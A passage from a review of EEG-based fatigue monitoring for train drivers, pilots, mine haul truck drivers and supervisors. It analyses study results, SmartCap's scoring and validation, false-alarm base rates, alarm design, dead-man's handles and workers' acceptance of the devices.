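| Beta further back | Up | 5.02, 4.43 | 3.50, 3.70 |
| Heart-rate variability | Up | −0.35, 0.32 | −0.31, 0.32 |
| Breathing rate | Down | 0.09, −0.08 | 0.13, −0.11 |
| Seconds to sound the horn | Up | 4.51, 3.68 | 11.65, 3.46 |

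(The heart and breathing figures are in standard deviations from each driver's own average.)

Drivers felt sleepier after the memory task in both settings, but their EEG did not change as expected. Average beta activity rose slightly on the real line but fell in the simulator. The other four EEG averages stayed level or fell. None of the statistical tests was significant for any measure.

### How much the train results rule out

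On the real railway line, no test could have reached significance. The researchers used a test that ranks the drivers' changes by size and compares the increases with the decreases. With six drivers, its lowest possible p-value is 2/2⁶, or 0.031, which occurs when all six change in the same direction. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers lowered the threshold because they were running several tests, and even two tests would lower it to 0.025.

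The simulator result is more informative. In the meta-analysis by Tran and colleagues, theta rose by about one standard deviation. A rise of that size would have taken average theta in the simulator from 5.87 to about 9, but it changed only to 5.81. A study of fourteen drivers is too small to rule out a slight rise, but it would probably have detected one that large.

However, the drivers may not have been tired enough. On the sleepiness scale, 3 means alert and 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, so the drivers on the real line were still close to alert after the memory task. The task was also demanding, so it would have caused active rather than passive fatigue. Going back to driving may have revived them, as the telephone call revived Mackworth's participants. Hamann and Carstengerdes avoided this problem by recording EEG during the tiring task.

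Drivers on the real line controlled the train's speed themselves, so their drives did not test supervision either. The simulated train regulated its own speed, and the driver only had to watch the speed and operate the dead-man's handle.

Drivers in both settings also spotted the orange targets faster in the second drive, probably because they had learned what to look for. The large improvement on the real line comes from only three drivers. Because there was no sign that performance had suffered, it is hard to say whether the EEG missed a dangerous state or there was none to detect.

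Bosch and colleagues conclude that heart-rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) and breathing rate are the most promising measures for train drivers. Both changed as predicted in both settings, but these changes weren't significant either. The heart data from the real line came from only five drivers, and the lowest possible p-value with that sample size is 0.0625.

Both changes could also mean that the drivers had relaxed. In the first drive, they had just put on unfamiliar sensors and were looking for orange targets for the first time. By the second, they had been sitting there for more than an hour. Relaxation would produce the same pattern in the simulator and on the train, so the agreement between the two settings is not strong evidence of fatigue. A comparison group that rested for the hour would have helped distinguish relaxation from fatigue. Heart-rate variability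 also showed no significant change in the earlier simulator study by Giorgi and colleagues.

The researchers also had trouble with the equipment. Vibration on the train interrupted USB connections, the sensors overloaded the Bluetooth link when several ran at once, and the eye tracker and cameras produced data too fast to record reliably. The researchers got EEG from all six drivers on the train and all 14 in the simulator, but blink data from only three of those on the train and heart data from only ten of those in the simulator. EEG was therefore the most reliably recorded physiological signal in the study, despite its reputation for fragility. But the cap used on the train had 64 wet-sponge electrodes, which would be impractical for daily work.

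Very few other researchers have recorded EEG on working trains. Bosch and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Song and colleagues, who found that drivers' heart rate and beta activity rose around stops and tunnels and attributed the rise to tension. Some of the extra beta activity may have come from muscles, if drivers moved more while stopping the train.

News reports in 2018 said that drivers on the high-speed line between Beijing and Shanghai were already using EEG caps regularly, but the reports relied on the manufacturer's account. Bosch and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on a fatigue detection system for high-speed trains that used a wireless EEG headset. Neither the manufacturer's account nor the system design shows how many drivers wore the caps or how often the warnings were correct.

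### EEG in the air and on the road

Aviation researchers have more experience recording EEG at work. The review *Electro-Encephalography and Electro-Oculography in Aeronautics* traces studies of EEG in flight back to the late 1950s. In a report for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, Nicholson and others (1995) looked for a way to warn airline pilots who were about to fall asleep. They recorded the EEG and eye movements of 12 first officers on Boeing 747 flights from London to Miami by day and back overnight, and identified sleepiness and sleep from the recordings.

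Sauvet, Bougard and colleagues (2014), in *In-Flight Automatic Detection of Vigilance States Using a Single EEG Channel*, tried to automate this kind of detection on overnight long-haul flights. But more than 30 years after the first officers' flights to Miami, Hamann and colleagues say there is still no viable system for monitoring pilots in operation.

Dehais, Duprès and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Pilot's Mental Workload Using ERPs and Spectral Power*, fitted each of 22 pilots with six dry electrodes. Each pilot flew one circuit and monitored an instructor flying another, while listening to a series of sounds with occasional odd ones. According to a summary by Neuroelectrics, which makes the headset, pilots had higher alpha and theta power at the back of the head when monitoring than when flying. Their brains also responded more strongly to the odd sounds, which suggests that they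 had attention to spare.

Alpha and theta were therefore higher when the job was easier, and fatigue is not needed to explain the increase. A fatigue alarm based on these rhythms might go off soon after a pilot switched on the autopilot. The alarm would need a separate baseline, recorded while a rested pilot was monitoring the autopilot.

In another in-flight experiment, described in the aeronautics review, Callan and colleagues found that the timing of pilots' alpha and theta waves adjusted less to the sound of an alarm when the pilots failed to hear it. This signal is closer to what a safety system must detect than a general measure of fatigue is, but it is available only after the alarm has sounded.

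Artefacts are a particular problem in a noisy, vibrating cockpit. The simplest remedy is to reject data that exceed a voltage limit. Giorgi and colleagues set the limit at 200 microvolts and lost only about 3 percent of their data from drivers in the simulator and on the road. *Investigating Cooperative Behavior in Ecological Settings* used a limit of 80 microvolts for pairs of pilots in a flight simulator and lost about half, even after removing blinks and filtering out everything above 14 Hz. These percentages are not comparable, because a low rejection rate can result from a clean recording or a generous limit. Whatever the cause, a live system that rejects half its data cannot monitor the pilot for much of the flight.

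Researchers can keep more data by removing only the noise from a segment. Independent component analysis, described earlier, cannot separate more sources than there are electrodes. *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (2025) notes that using fewer electrodes for comfort can therefore rule the method out.

Dehais and colleagues instead used artefact subspace reconstruction. The program first measures how the voltages at the different electrodes normally vary together in a clean recording. During the flight, it checks each short stretch for patterns much stronger than normal, removes them and estimates the missing signal from what remains. Hamann and colleagues consider this effective for dry electrodes in real flight, but say it is still difficult to do fast enough for live use. Strict settings could also remove a burst of strong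 alpha in a sleepy pilot, because such a burst is unusual too.

### Headbands small enough to wear at work

Van Klaren, Maij and colleagues (2024) tested ear electrodes in *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*. Researchers are also developing small headbands. Bennett (2026) describes a neoprene headband with six embroidered electrodes that sit over the forehead and temples, just below the hairline. Foam behind each electrode presses it against the skin.

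Ten healthy people tried the headband and a commercial cap with wet-sponge electrodes. The headband detected the rise in alpha when they closed their eyes (p = 0.01) and the brain's response to unusual sounds (p = 0.014) and images (p = 0.013). They also found it more comfortable than the cap.

These are sensible first tests, since a headband that failed them would be useless. But closing the eyes causes one of the largest changes in the EEG, and changes from fatigue are much harder to detect. The experiment did not test fatigue or work, and ten people are too few to show that the two devices perform equally well. Electrode position also limits such a headband. It can record theta at the front of the head, but alpha and the response to a flickering display are strongest at the back.

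### How SmartCap scores a driver

The best-documented commercial device is SmartCap, which mining companies use mainly for haul truck drivers. According to the CRC Association, an Australian research organization, the engineer Dan Bongers developed it after a member of his research center complained that no existing fatigue monitor worked on mining trucks. The mining company Anglo American supplied two test sites and A$2 million for trials. The sensors were originally sewn into a baseball cap, but the current version is a band that fits inside a cap or hard hat and sends its results to a display in the cab.

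The maker explains the scoring in SmartCap Technologies' *Fatigue Levels*. Every second, the device calculates the frequency spectrum of the latest five seconds of EEG. It then calculates 13 numbers, one for each frequency from 1 to 13 Hz:

x(k) = power at k Hz / total power from 13 to 30 Hz

The 13 numbers cover delta, theta and alpha, each scaled by beta. The developers tried hundreds of combinations and chose the one that worked best. A set of neural networks, trained on recordings of people doing the psychomotor vigilance task and the Oxford Sleep Resistance (OSLER) test, converts the numbers into a fatigue level. In the second test, people respond to a faint light every few seconds, and a series of missed responses suggests they have fallen asleep.

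Dividing by beta cancels out differences in overall signal strength. If one driver's skull weakens every frequency by half, the ratios stay the same. Dividing does not correct for a driver's naturally strong alpha waves, but the company says drivers do not need to calibrate the device because its networks learned to handle such differences from a large and varied group of people.

Muscle activity can also distort the ratios. Suppose power at 10 Hz is 12 units and total beta is 8, giving a ratio of 1.5. If the driver clenches their jaw, adding 8 units to beta, the ratio falls to 0.75, as if the driver had become more alert. The effect on the final level depends on the networks, which may have learned to recognize some muscle activity.

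The display shows level 2, 3, 3+ or 4. The device reports a level only after getting the same result seven times in a row, based on at least 17 seconds of EEG. If this does not happen within a minute, it shows "fatigue unknown". It requires further confirmation before going from 3+ to 4. The company says level 4 means a higher risk of a microsleep (a few seconds of involuntary sleep), not that one has happened or is about to.

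EU-OSHA's *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a 2024 case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes an unnamed headband whose history and alert levels match SmartCap's. At first, the headband warns only the driver, who may respond by changing posture or taking a break. If the driver stays at level 4 for two minutes, the system alerts the employer, whose fatigue policy may require the driver to pull over. In early trials, a supervisor might suggest a 15-minute nap or a coffee, or move the driver to other work.

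### What the laboratory tests found

In the main independent test, the Monash University Accident Research Centre compared SmartCap's readings with the OSLER test. SmartCap Technologies says the researchers found its algorithm "94.7% accurate" in identifying significant impairment. A University of Chile report, which Bongers (2015) circulated to customers as *SmartCap Validation*, gives the fuller results.

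The Monash researchers counted a person as impaired after at least four missed responses in a row, or about 12 seconds without an answer. This happened in 6.25 percent of the data. SmartCap detected 94.74 percent of these episodes, a figure the company calls accuracy. It also gave a false alarm in about 18 percent of the remaining data, so about 74 percent of its alarms were false. Overall, it classified about 83 percent of the data correctly.

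These percentages are exactly what 304 readings would give if 19 were impaired, 18 of those were detected, and there were 51 false alarms. If the dataset was that small, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74 to almost 100 percent because of sampling error alone. Several of the 19 impaired readings may also have come from the same person, which would make the estimate even less certain.

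The Chilean researchers caution against applying these figures directly to mines. The Monash researchers averaged the readings over a minute and included a level 5, for sleep, that drivers never see. The Chilean researchers also point out that some false alarms may have been useful, because a person can be close to falling asleep without missing a response at that moment.

The Chilean researchers ran their own tests for the mining company Codelco. Fifteen people, seven of whom had slept four hours or less, wore SmartCap and a clinical EEG system at the same time while watching a screen for crosses that slowly turned green. The two recordings had similar spectra, so the band was evidently picking up EEG. The fatigue levels it reported were generally higher later in the day and after too little sleep.

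Individual results were less clear. EEG signs that someone was starting to fall asleep did not always raise the SmartCap level. Two miners on the same night shift spent very different amounts of time at each level, and the researchers could not tell whether one was more fatigued or just had a different EEG. Bongers reports in the covering letter that the signal was reliable and that fatigue followed the expected daily pattern, but does not mention these doubts. The omission matters more for safety than the daily pattern does, because an alarm has to be right about the individual driver.

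The report also warned that chewing gum produces a lasting artefact. In the mine data, which SmartCap's maker supplied, the device lost a usable signal less than 20 percent of the time. Twenty percent of a 12-hour shift is 2.4 hours.

### What the mines can show

In *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies*, Bongers analyzed 2.4 million hours of SmartCap use by 3,824 people at mines in the United States, Australia and Chile. He had no separate measure of fatigue, so he checked whether the SmartCap scores changed as fatigue would be expected to. The scores rose and fell with the time of day in patterns that were consistent for each person, and they showed that drivers were more alert after an alarm. All five tests were significant at p < 0.01.

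With 2.4 million hours of data, even a tiny effect would be statistically significant. A poor monitor could also pass some of the tests easily. An alarm goes off when the score is unusually high, so the next scores will tend to be lower even if the driver ignores the alarm. Hours with more alarms also had higher average fatigue scores, but the device calculates both from the same EEG. The daily pattern is better evidence, because the algorithm does not use the time of day. This pattern suggests the score contains information about sleepiness, but not that an alarm identifies the right driver at the right moment. Bongers calls the method a "preliminary step to experimental validation" in the slides for the talk, *External Validation of Fatigue Monitoring Technologies*.

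Canadian researcher Emily Tetzlaff studied 17 haul truck drivers at a Mexican gold mine owned by the Canadian company Torex Gold. TimminsToday (2022) reports that the drivers wore the band for six or seven hours of a ten-hour shift, over ten day shifts and then ten night shifts. Fatigue peaked on the tenth day, at the change to nights. Alarms were equally common by day and by night, which does not fully match the daily pattern in Bongers's data, but the sample was small.

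Three of the drivers, all from the same crew, accounted for 79 percent of the alarms in one period. EU-OSHA reports a similar concentration across workplaces, where 4 to 7 percent of workers account for 75 percent of risk events, and suggests that the device can reveal undiagnosed conditions such as sleep apnea. A classifier that misreads certain people's EEG would also produce this pattern. A mine could test which explanation is right by sending drivers with many alarms and drivers with few for the same sleep assessment, without telling the clinic which were which.

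The Mexican study aimed to find out whether live feedback could improve the management of fatigue and whether operators would find the device usable, according to a project description from Mitacs, a Canadian research funder. It was not designed to measure accuracy. All the drivers agreed to keep wearing the device, and Torex extended the project to another 55 truck operators, then planned to add 103 more workers. If Torex had randomly chosen which crews got the headbands first, it could have compared their incidents with those of crews still waiting.

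The most impressive claim comes from a mine that made the device mandatory in 2012 for drivers of its 83 haul trucks. Alarms went to staff in a central control room, who then intervened. EU-OSHA says that fatigue incidents fell "to almost zero", but it does not say how many there had been before, how the mine defined them or how long the improvement lasted, and it mentions no comparison group.

Without these details, chance could explain the fall. A fleet that averages two incidents a year will have none about one year in seven, even if nothing changes. Companies also tend to buy safety equipment after a bad period, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway. Even if the improvement was real, the headband may not have caused all of it, since the mine introduced it as part of a wider fatigue program and the drivers knew that the control room was watching.

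The National Mining Association describes a pilot of the device with haul truck drivers at another mine, Barrick Gold's Cortez mine in Nevada. The pilot also tried two-minute tests on a tablet. *Advancements and Challenges in Fatigue Risk Management in the Mining Industry*, a conference presentation by Tetzlaff (2025), reports one alarm per 22 operator hours. Tetzlaff was by then working with Wenco, the mining technology company that now sells SmartCap. A low alarm rate makes the system easier to tolerate, but it cannot show how many microsleeps the device missed.

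### Sleepy drivers and rested supervisors

SmartCap Technologies says that its device measures only a person's "ability to resist sleep". This makes sense for someone driving a heavy truck at three in the morning. But a well-rested air traffic controller can resist sleep easily and still miss two converging aircraft while thinking about something else, and the device could correctly show level 2 throughout.

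SmartCap could also make the opposite mistake and classify a quiet but alert supervisor as sleepy. The pilots in the flight experiment had higher alpha and theta while monitoring than while flying. If beta does not rise as well, the ratios that SmartCap uses will go up. The neural networks might make this mistake because they were trained on tests in which sleepiness was the main cause of missed responses.

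To resolve this, researchers would need to test rested people on a long monitoring task, such as Mackworth's clock, rather than collect more data from truck drivers. They would then compare the device's readings before signals people missed with its readings before signals they noticed at the same point in the watch. If the device showed level 2 before most of the misses, it would be of little use to supervisors, even if it detected every microsleep in a mine.

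Wenco has begun using the headband in control rooms. *From Haul Trucks to Control Rooms* (Tetzlaff, 2026) compares control-room staff with haul truck operators and drivers of transport vehicles. It reports that control-room staff had a sustained heavy workload, while transport drivers had long periods of monotony. The presentation gives no sample sizes and does not compare the readings with missed alarms or other errors.

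Tetzlaff interprets the readings as a measure of "neuro-workload" as well as fatigue. In one example, the average fatigue level was about five times as high around a demanding incident, and production was about 22 percent lower. She attributes the higher fatigue to the mental demands of the incident. But the laboratory tests checked the device against sleepiness, not workload. A high workload tends to raise beta and slightly lower alpha, which could make some of the device's ratios fall.

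## What a usable fatigue alarm requires

Supervisors are probably alert for most of a shift, so a fatigue alarm has to pick out a few impaired minutes among hundreds of alert ones. The share of alarms that are true depends on the alarm's sensitivity (the share of impaired minutes in which it goes off), its specificity (the share of alert minutes in which it stays silent) and the base rate (the share of all minutes in which the operator is impaired). Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that the share of true alarms is especially important because operators can learn it from experience, but never see the alarm's sensitivity or specificity.

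### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an eight-hour shift consists of 480 one-minute windows, and the operator is impaired in 2 percent of them, or 9.6 on average. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 84 percent, the best accuracy that Sebastiani and colleagues reported for air traffic controllers. Then:

true alarms = 0.84 × 9.6 ≈ 8

false alarms = 0.16 × 470.4 ≈ 75

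share of alarms that are true = 8 / (8 + 75) ≈ 10 percent

The operator would get a false alarm about every six minutes, and only about one alarm in ten would be correct. These figures rest on illustrative inputs. Researchers have no good estimate of how many minutes of a shift a supervisor spends impaired, and the number depends on how they define impairment.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how often the operator is impaired. If the operator were impaired 10 percent of the time, as might happen late in a night shift, 37 percent of the same detector's alarms would be true. If the operator were impaired 0.2 percent of the time, about 1 percent would be true. In the Monash test of SmartCap, 6.25 percent of the data came from impaired people, and about a quarter of the alarms were true. With the same sensitivity and specificity, one in ten would be true if 2 percent of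 the data came from impaired people. A test on sleepy people therefore makes an alarm look more trustworthy than it would be with rested supervisors.

For half the alarms to be right, false alarms would also have to fall to eight per shift, which requires a specificity of about 98.3 percent at the same sensitivity. Raising the alarm threshold can't achieve this because it also removes true alarms. If the readings follow bell curves, a threshold high enough to make half the alarms right would raise specificity to 99.4 percent but cut sensitivity to about 30 percent. The operator would get about three true alarms and three false ones per shift, and the system would miss most impaired minutes.

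Overall accuracy does not reflect this. A detector that never sounded an alarm would be right in 98 percent of minutes, compared with 84 percent for the detector in the example.

### Waiting for several bad minutes

One remedy is to sound the alarm only after three flagged minutes in a row. If the detector's errors in each minute are independent, and an unbroken run of flagged minutes counts as one alarm, this reduces false alarms from about 63 per shift to fewer than two. If all the impairment comes in one ten-minute episode, the system still has a 98 percent chance of detecting it, and more than a third of the alarms would be true.

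The drawback is that the alarm cannot sound until the third minute of the episode, and on average it would take a little over four minutes. This delay hardly matters if fatigue builds up over half an hour. But if the ten impaired minutes came as five separate two-minute lapses, the system would miss about four of the five. The lapses that O'Connell and colleagues studied, which developed over roughly 20 seconds, could fail to show up at all in a one-minute average.

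The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A controller with naturally strong alpha or a clenched jaw may produce misleading readings for many minutes. If each false reading were followed by another half the time, the three-minute rule would produce about nine false alarms per shift, and only about one alarm in ten would be true, as before. Developers therefore need to test such a rule on continuous recordings of whole shifts, because they cannot work out its benefit from the accuracy of single segments.

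The average of four independent one-minute readings has half as much noise as a single reading, which would raise both sensitivity and specificity in the example to 97.7 percent. But averaging also cannot remove an error that all four readings share.

### Matching the threshold to the response

How sure a system needs to be depends on what it will do. Let p be the probability that the operator is impaired, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the harm that the response would prevent if the operator really is impaired. Responding is worthwhile when

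p × M > (1 − p) × F

In the example, p is about 10 percent after an alarm, so responding is worthwhile only if M is more than nine times F. When the detector is silent, p is about 0.4 percent, and M has to be more than about 260 times F. The EEG therefore changes the decision only when M/F is between about 9 and 260. Above that range, everyone should get the response on a timer. Below it, this alarm alone is not a good enough reason to respond.

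| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prompt | A brief distraction and some loss of trust | A drifting operator gets no early reminder | Weak |
| Break | Someone has to cover the position | Fatigue keeps building | Moderate |
| Added tasks | A busy operator becomes busier | A bored operator stays disengaged | Moderate, plus evidence of low workload |
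| Handover to a colleague | The colleague takes over without a full picture of the situation | An impaired person stays in charge | Strong, ideally from two kinds of signal |
| Safe stop | Delay, and sometimes a new hazard | Nobody is in control | Very strong, such as no reply to a direct call |

The last two responses also depend on the job. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a controller's sector still has aircraft in it after the controller stops working. A pilot flying alone has no colleague in the next seat. Where one pilot rests while the other flies, a false alarm would wake the resting pilot, whom the crew will need rested later.

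Another option requires no action from the operator. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft test protocol for cars, describes a "high sensitivity mode" in which the car's safety systems warn or intervene earlier because the driver is impaired. Control-room software could similarly warn of aircraft conflicts sooner when the controller seems tired. A false fatigue alarm would then cause only a few unnecessary conflict warnings, so the alarm's threshold could be low.

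A system can also begin with a minor response, such as a prompt, and move to a more drastic one if the signs of fatigue continue. It then needs a separate threshold for each step and a way to tell whether the previous step worked. Pressing a button to dismiss the prompt is poor evidence of recovery, since train drivers can operate a pedal while nearly asleep.

### How long the remedies work

Breaks have the best evidence for relieving mental fatigue. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after a half-hour break. Handing over to a rested colleague should work as soon as the colleague understands the situation. But the colleague's vigilance will soon start to fall too, so one handover may not be enough for the rest of a shift.

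A prompt may work only briefly. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, recorded EEG from people operating a device that brakes German trains if the driver stops working a pedal. When its warning horn interrupted one participant's light sleep, beta activity increased, followed by alpha, indicating that the person had roused. The researchers proposed that such moments of arousal interrupt periods of low vigilance without preventing them. Mackworth's telephone call improved detection, but it was a single unexpected message from an experimenter and may not show how people respond to repeated warnings during a shift.

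Extra tasks help, at least while people are doing them. Participants in Bodala and colleagues' experiment spotted an intruder sooner when rain made the scene harder to watch. For air traffic controllers, EEG-driven automation seemed to slow the loss of vigilance without stopping it. A bored operator may well lose focus again when the extra work ends.

An employer could measure these effects in a trial. After each alarm, the system would randomly give the operator a prompt, a few minutes of extra work or no response, and researchers would compare how well operators detected test signals over the next half hour. Randomizing the responses would show whether the alarms improve alertness, which SmartCap's mine data could not. For safety, the trial would have to exclude the most serious alarms.

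### How people treat alarms that are often wrong

Manzey and colleagues studied trust in alarms in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. Participants did two or three tasks at once, including a quality-control task with an alarm. The researchers changed how often faults occurred so that the alarm was right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time. When participants could not check the alarm and it was right half the time or less, most of them ignored a substantial number of alarms.

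Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people responded quickly when at least 39 percent of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25 percent were. In another, most people responded to about the same share of alarms as they believed were true. An operator who did this with the fatigue alarm in the example would respond to about one alarm in ten. Unless the operator could tell which alarms were true, they would act on fewer than one of the eight true alarms in a shift, on average.

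People ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other information. This held even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload affected the result. Being able to check may explain why real air traffic controllers seem more tolerant of false alarms than people in laboratories, since a controller can check an alert about a possible aircraft conflict by looking at the radar display. In a field study of these alerts, 45 percent were false, but controllers at centers with more false alerts showed no sign of missing the true ones or responding to them later.

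A fatigue alarm is harder to check because the operator can only compare it with how tired they feel, and people judge their own fatigue poorly. Someone who feels fine after the first 20 alarms may reasonably conclude that the device does not work. A control-room supervisor might trust the alarm more, but would have to decide whether to overrule a colleague who says they are alert.

A short reaction test could provide the missing check. If the test has 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are unrelated to those of the EEG, failing it after an EEG alarm would raise the operator's probability of impairment from about 10 to 30 percent. That might justify a break, but probably not a safe stop. The test might also briefly restore the alertness it is meant to measure, because it would interrupt the monotony.

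### Dead man's handles and vigilance pedals

EEG is worth its cost only if it detects impairment that cheaper devices miss. German trains already have a cheaper device, the SIFA pedal, which the driver must hold down and briefly release at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't release it, a lamp comes on, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds and the train brakes at 35. The train also stops if the driver lets go for more than five seconds.

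Peter and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 train drivers, who said that operating the device became "second nature" within months. Some described drivers who had closed their eyes or were snoring but still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, had already described the spontaneous rhythm that drivers develop.

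Peter and colleagues had people operate the pedal for 160 minutes with their eyes closed in a dark, silent laboratory chamber. One person's EEG showed long periods of drowsiness and light sleep, but that person kept releasing the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and never received a warning. The EEG suggested that people roused themselves briefly for each release. These were sample recordings of people with nothing else to do, so they cannot show how often this happens on a train.

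More recent reports from trains and trams fit this pattern. Four tram drivers told the BBC that they had fallen asleep at the controls and that the dead man's handle had not stopped the tram, according to Inside Croydon's *Safety handles on speeding trams have failed, BBC reports* (2017). In the simulator study by Bosch and colleagues, drivers missed an average of 0.47 reminders from the handle in the first drive and 0.43 in the second, even though they felt sleepier by then. None of the operators on French tram networks who spoke to Foot and Doniol-Shaw for *Questions raised on the design of the "dead-man" device installed on trams* (2008) could recall a case where the device had improved safety. The handle is a poor fatigue detector, though it could still be worth having for the rare driver who collapses.

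In the SIFA experiment, EEG revealed light sleep that the pedal did not. But an eyelid camera might also have caught a sleeping driver, and it needs no electrodes.

### Steering sensors and eyelid cameras

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the standard for drowsiness warnings in new cars, vans, trucks and buses. The vehicle must warn drivers by the time they reach level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") on the nine-point sleepiness scale. Manufacturers test the system on at least ten people. It passes if its average sensitivity is above 40 percent, or 35 percent in tests on an open road, or if the lower end of the 90 percent confidence interval is above 20 percent.

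A system can therefore miss more than half of the drowsy episodes in the test and still pass. The regulation sets no minimum specificity and only requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid or minimize errors. A system that warned everyone constantly would get a perfect score in the sensitivity test. The European Commission says it chose a "realistic and attainable" level because the technology was still fairly immature.

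These figures do not show how well eyelid cameras perform, because the regulation requires the system to analyze how the person is driving and allows physiological measures only as a supplement. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, many systems already on the road rely mainly on steering data, which a supervisor does not provide when the vehicle steers itself. Manufacturers may also exclude up to the first 30 minutes of results while the system learns a driver's habits. By then, much of the vigilance decrement seen in the laboratory would have happened.

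Manufacturers may use EEG or eyelid closure as the reference for testing a warning system if they show that their measure corresponds to level 8. This role may suit EEG better than monitoring every operator, because a few dozen test drivers can put up with gel electrodes for a day, and researchers can inspect the recordings afterward.

Cameras could work for supervisors, because people blink whether or not they are steering. EEG would justify its extra cost only if it caught times when the operator is impaired but their eyes look normal. In Giorgi and colleagues' simulator study of professional drivers, blink rate tracked the drivers' reactions at least as well as EEG did.

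Requiring the EEG and a camera to agree before an alarm sounds would reduce false alarms. If the camera were also 84 percent sensitive and specific, and its errors were unrelated to those of the EEG, this rule would produce about seven true and 12 false alarms per shift. But the camera would miss a supervisor who stared at the screen while thinking about something else, so the rule would block the EEG's alarm in the case where EEG is most needed. If either signal could set off the alarm, the system would catch nearly every impaired minute but produce about 138 false alarms per shift.

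### Reaction tests

Talebi, Rogers and Drews (2026) gave smartwatches to 46 haul truck operators at three mines. Every hour or two, during a pause in their work, the operators rated their sleepiness and took a reaction test, tapping the watch each time its screen changed. Each test had 20 screen changes and took less than a minute. Reaction times averaged 573 milliseconds between 2 and 5 a.m., compared with 546 for most of the rest of the day.

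The difference between the two average reaction times fits the daily rhythm of alertness, but it would be hard to use in an alarm because individual responses had a standard deviation of about 140 milliseconds. If the responses followed bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would misclassify about 46 percent of them. Averaging 20 responses and comparing the result with the operator's own baseline should help. But when Talebi and colleagues compared operators with their own baselines from before the shift, they found no reliable difference between night and day shifts. They also found no significant correlation between reaction times and how sleepy the operators felt.

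The researchers removed about 34 percent of the responses, including all those slower than 1,250 milliseconds. Very slow responses may be the lapses that matter most for safety, so removing them could have hidden much of the effect of fatigue. The researchers also proposed an alarm threshold of 590 milliseconds, but they based it on one operator's data and say each person would need their own.

Reaction tests measure performance directly, and a watch is much easier to wear than an EEG cap. But reaction tests can't detect fatigue that sets in between tests, so a controller could pass at 2:00 and lose track of the traffic at 2:30. EEG has the advantage of measuring continuously, but heart-rate and breathing sensors do this too.

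To compare these devices fairly, researchers would test them all at the same time on the same supervisors, with each set to produce the same number of false alarms, such as two per shift. They would then count how many of the signals the supervisors missed came after a warning from each device. The comparison should also include a simple timer.

### When the signal disappears

A loose electrode or a dropped wireless connection can leave the system with no reading. If the software then reports that the operator is alert, its output will be the same for a broken headset as for an alert operator. The mistake would also be hard to notice if the base rate of fatigue were 2 percent, because a detector that always reported "alert" would still be right 98 percent of the time.

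Suppose the system loses the signal in 20 percent of minutes and counts those minutes as alert. If the losses are unrelated to fatigue, sensitivity falls from 84 to 67 percent. But tired people may slump, rub their faces or shift the headset, so the system could lose the signal more often when they are impaired. If it lost the signal in half of the impaired minutes, sensitivity would fall to 42 percent.

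Treating every missing minute as fatigue would be no better, because it would add 96 alarms to an eight-hour shift. The system needs a third state, "unknown", like the one on SmartCap's display. It could ignore gaps of a few seconds. If a gap lasted longer, it could notify the operator that monitoring had stopped, and after a minute or two it could switch to a camera or alert a colleague to check. It should also record the failure as an equipment fault, so nobody mistakes it for fatigue.

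Missing data also affect the rule that waits for three flagged minutes in a row. If one minute in five is unreadable at random, only about half of all three-minute stretches will be complete, so a gap should not reset the count. The system could instead require three flagged minutes among the last five readable ones, although this would cause more false alarms and base some decisions on older data.

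Existing safety equipment follows the principle that a failure must be visible. The EU regulation requires a constant warning light when something blocks a drowsiness sensor, except for brief interruptions such as sun glare. The train vigilance system in EKE-Electronics' *VCS* applies the brakes if it loses power. Braking is a sensible default for most trains, but a cockpit or control room needs a fallback that keeps someone in charge.

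Researchers should include minutes with unreadable EEG when they report sensitivity. If they leave them out, a headset that lost its signal every time the operator fell asleep could still achieve perfect sensitivity.

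## What operators accept and what the law allows

Even an accurate fatigue alarm would fail if operators refused to wear it or wore it incorrectly. Researchers have asked mine drivers, air traffic controllers and pilots what they would accept. Many disliked wearing devices on their heads, and controllers were especially worried about who would see the readings. The law limits what employers may do with such readings, and no regulator appears to require EEG monitoring at work.

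### Drivers who have used EEG caps

Haul truck drivers are among the few workers who have used EEG fatigue monitors on ordinary shifts. *The Experience and Management of Fatigue* (Drews, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) describes eight discussion groups with just over 40 drivers at two mines in the western United States. The mines' monitoring systems included an EEG cap and a camera that measured eye closure.

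Drivers called the EEG device the "joke cap". One described getting readings of 4, a high fatigue level, while wide awake. Another slept for 20 minutes with the cap on and said it never sounded an alarm. Drivers also found the cap uncomfortable, had to change its batteries several times a shift and sometimes had to restart it. Its alarms startled them.

These stories help explain why drivers distrusted the cap, but they cannot establish how often it was wrong. People judge their own alertness poorly, and talkative critics may dominate a discussion group. Some drivers said they would welcome a device that reliably caught microsleeps, and one preferred the cap to having a camera "staring at me".

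The camera was meant to improve safety, but it gave false alarms when drivers looked at their side mirrors, so they avoided looking at them. Many drivers also did not know when an event recorded by the camera could lead to discipline.

Lee (2022), in *Exploring Fatigue Management of Haul Truck Drivers Through a Socio-Technical Perspective*, followed these discussions with a survey of 302 drivers at four mines. Only 10 drivers ranked an EEG cap as their first choice, compared with 63 for a wristband that tracks sleep and 146 for no monitoring at all. The cap came last for 139 drivers and the camera for 144. (Drivers could give several options the same rank.)

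Most of these drivers were judging a device that their own mine did not use. The mine with EEG caps supplied 51 of the 302 responses, while 233 came from a mine with cameras. Even at the EEG mine, where drivers had experience with the caps, 69 percent still favored no monitoring.

### What controllers and pilots would accept

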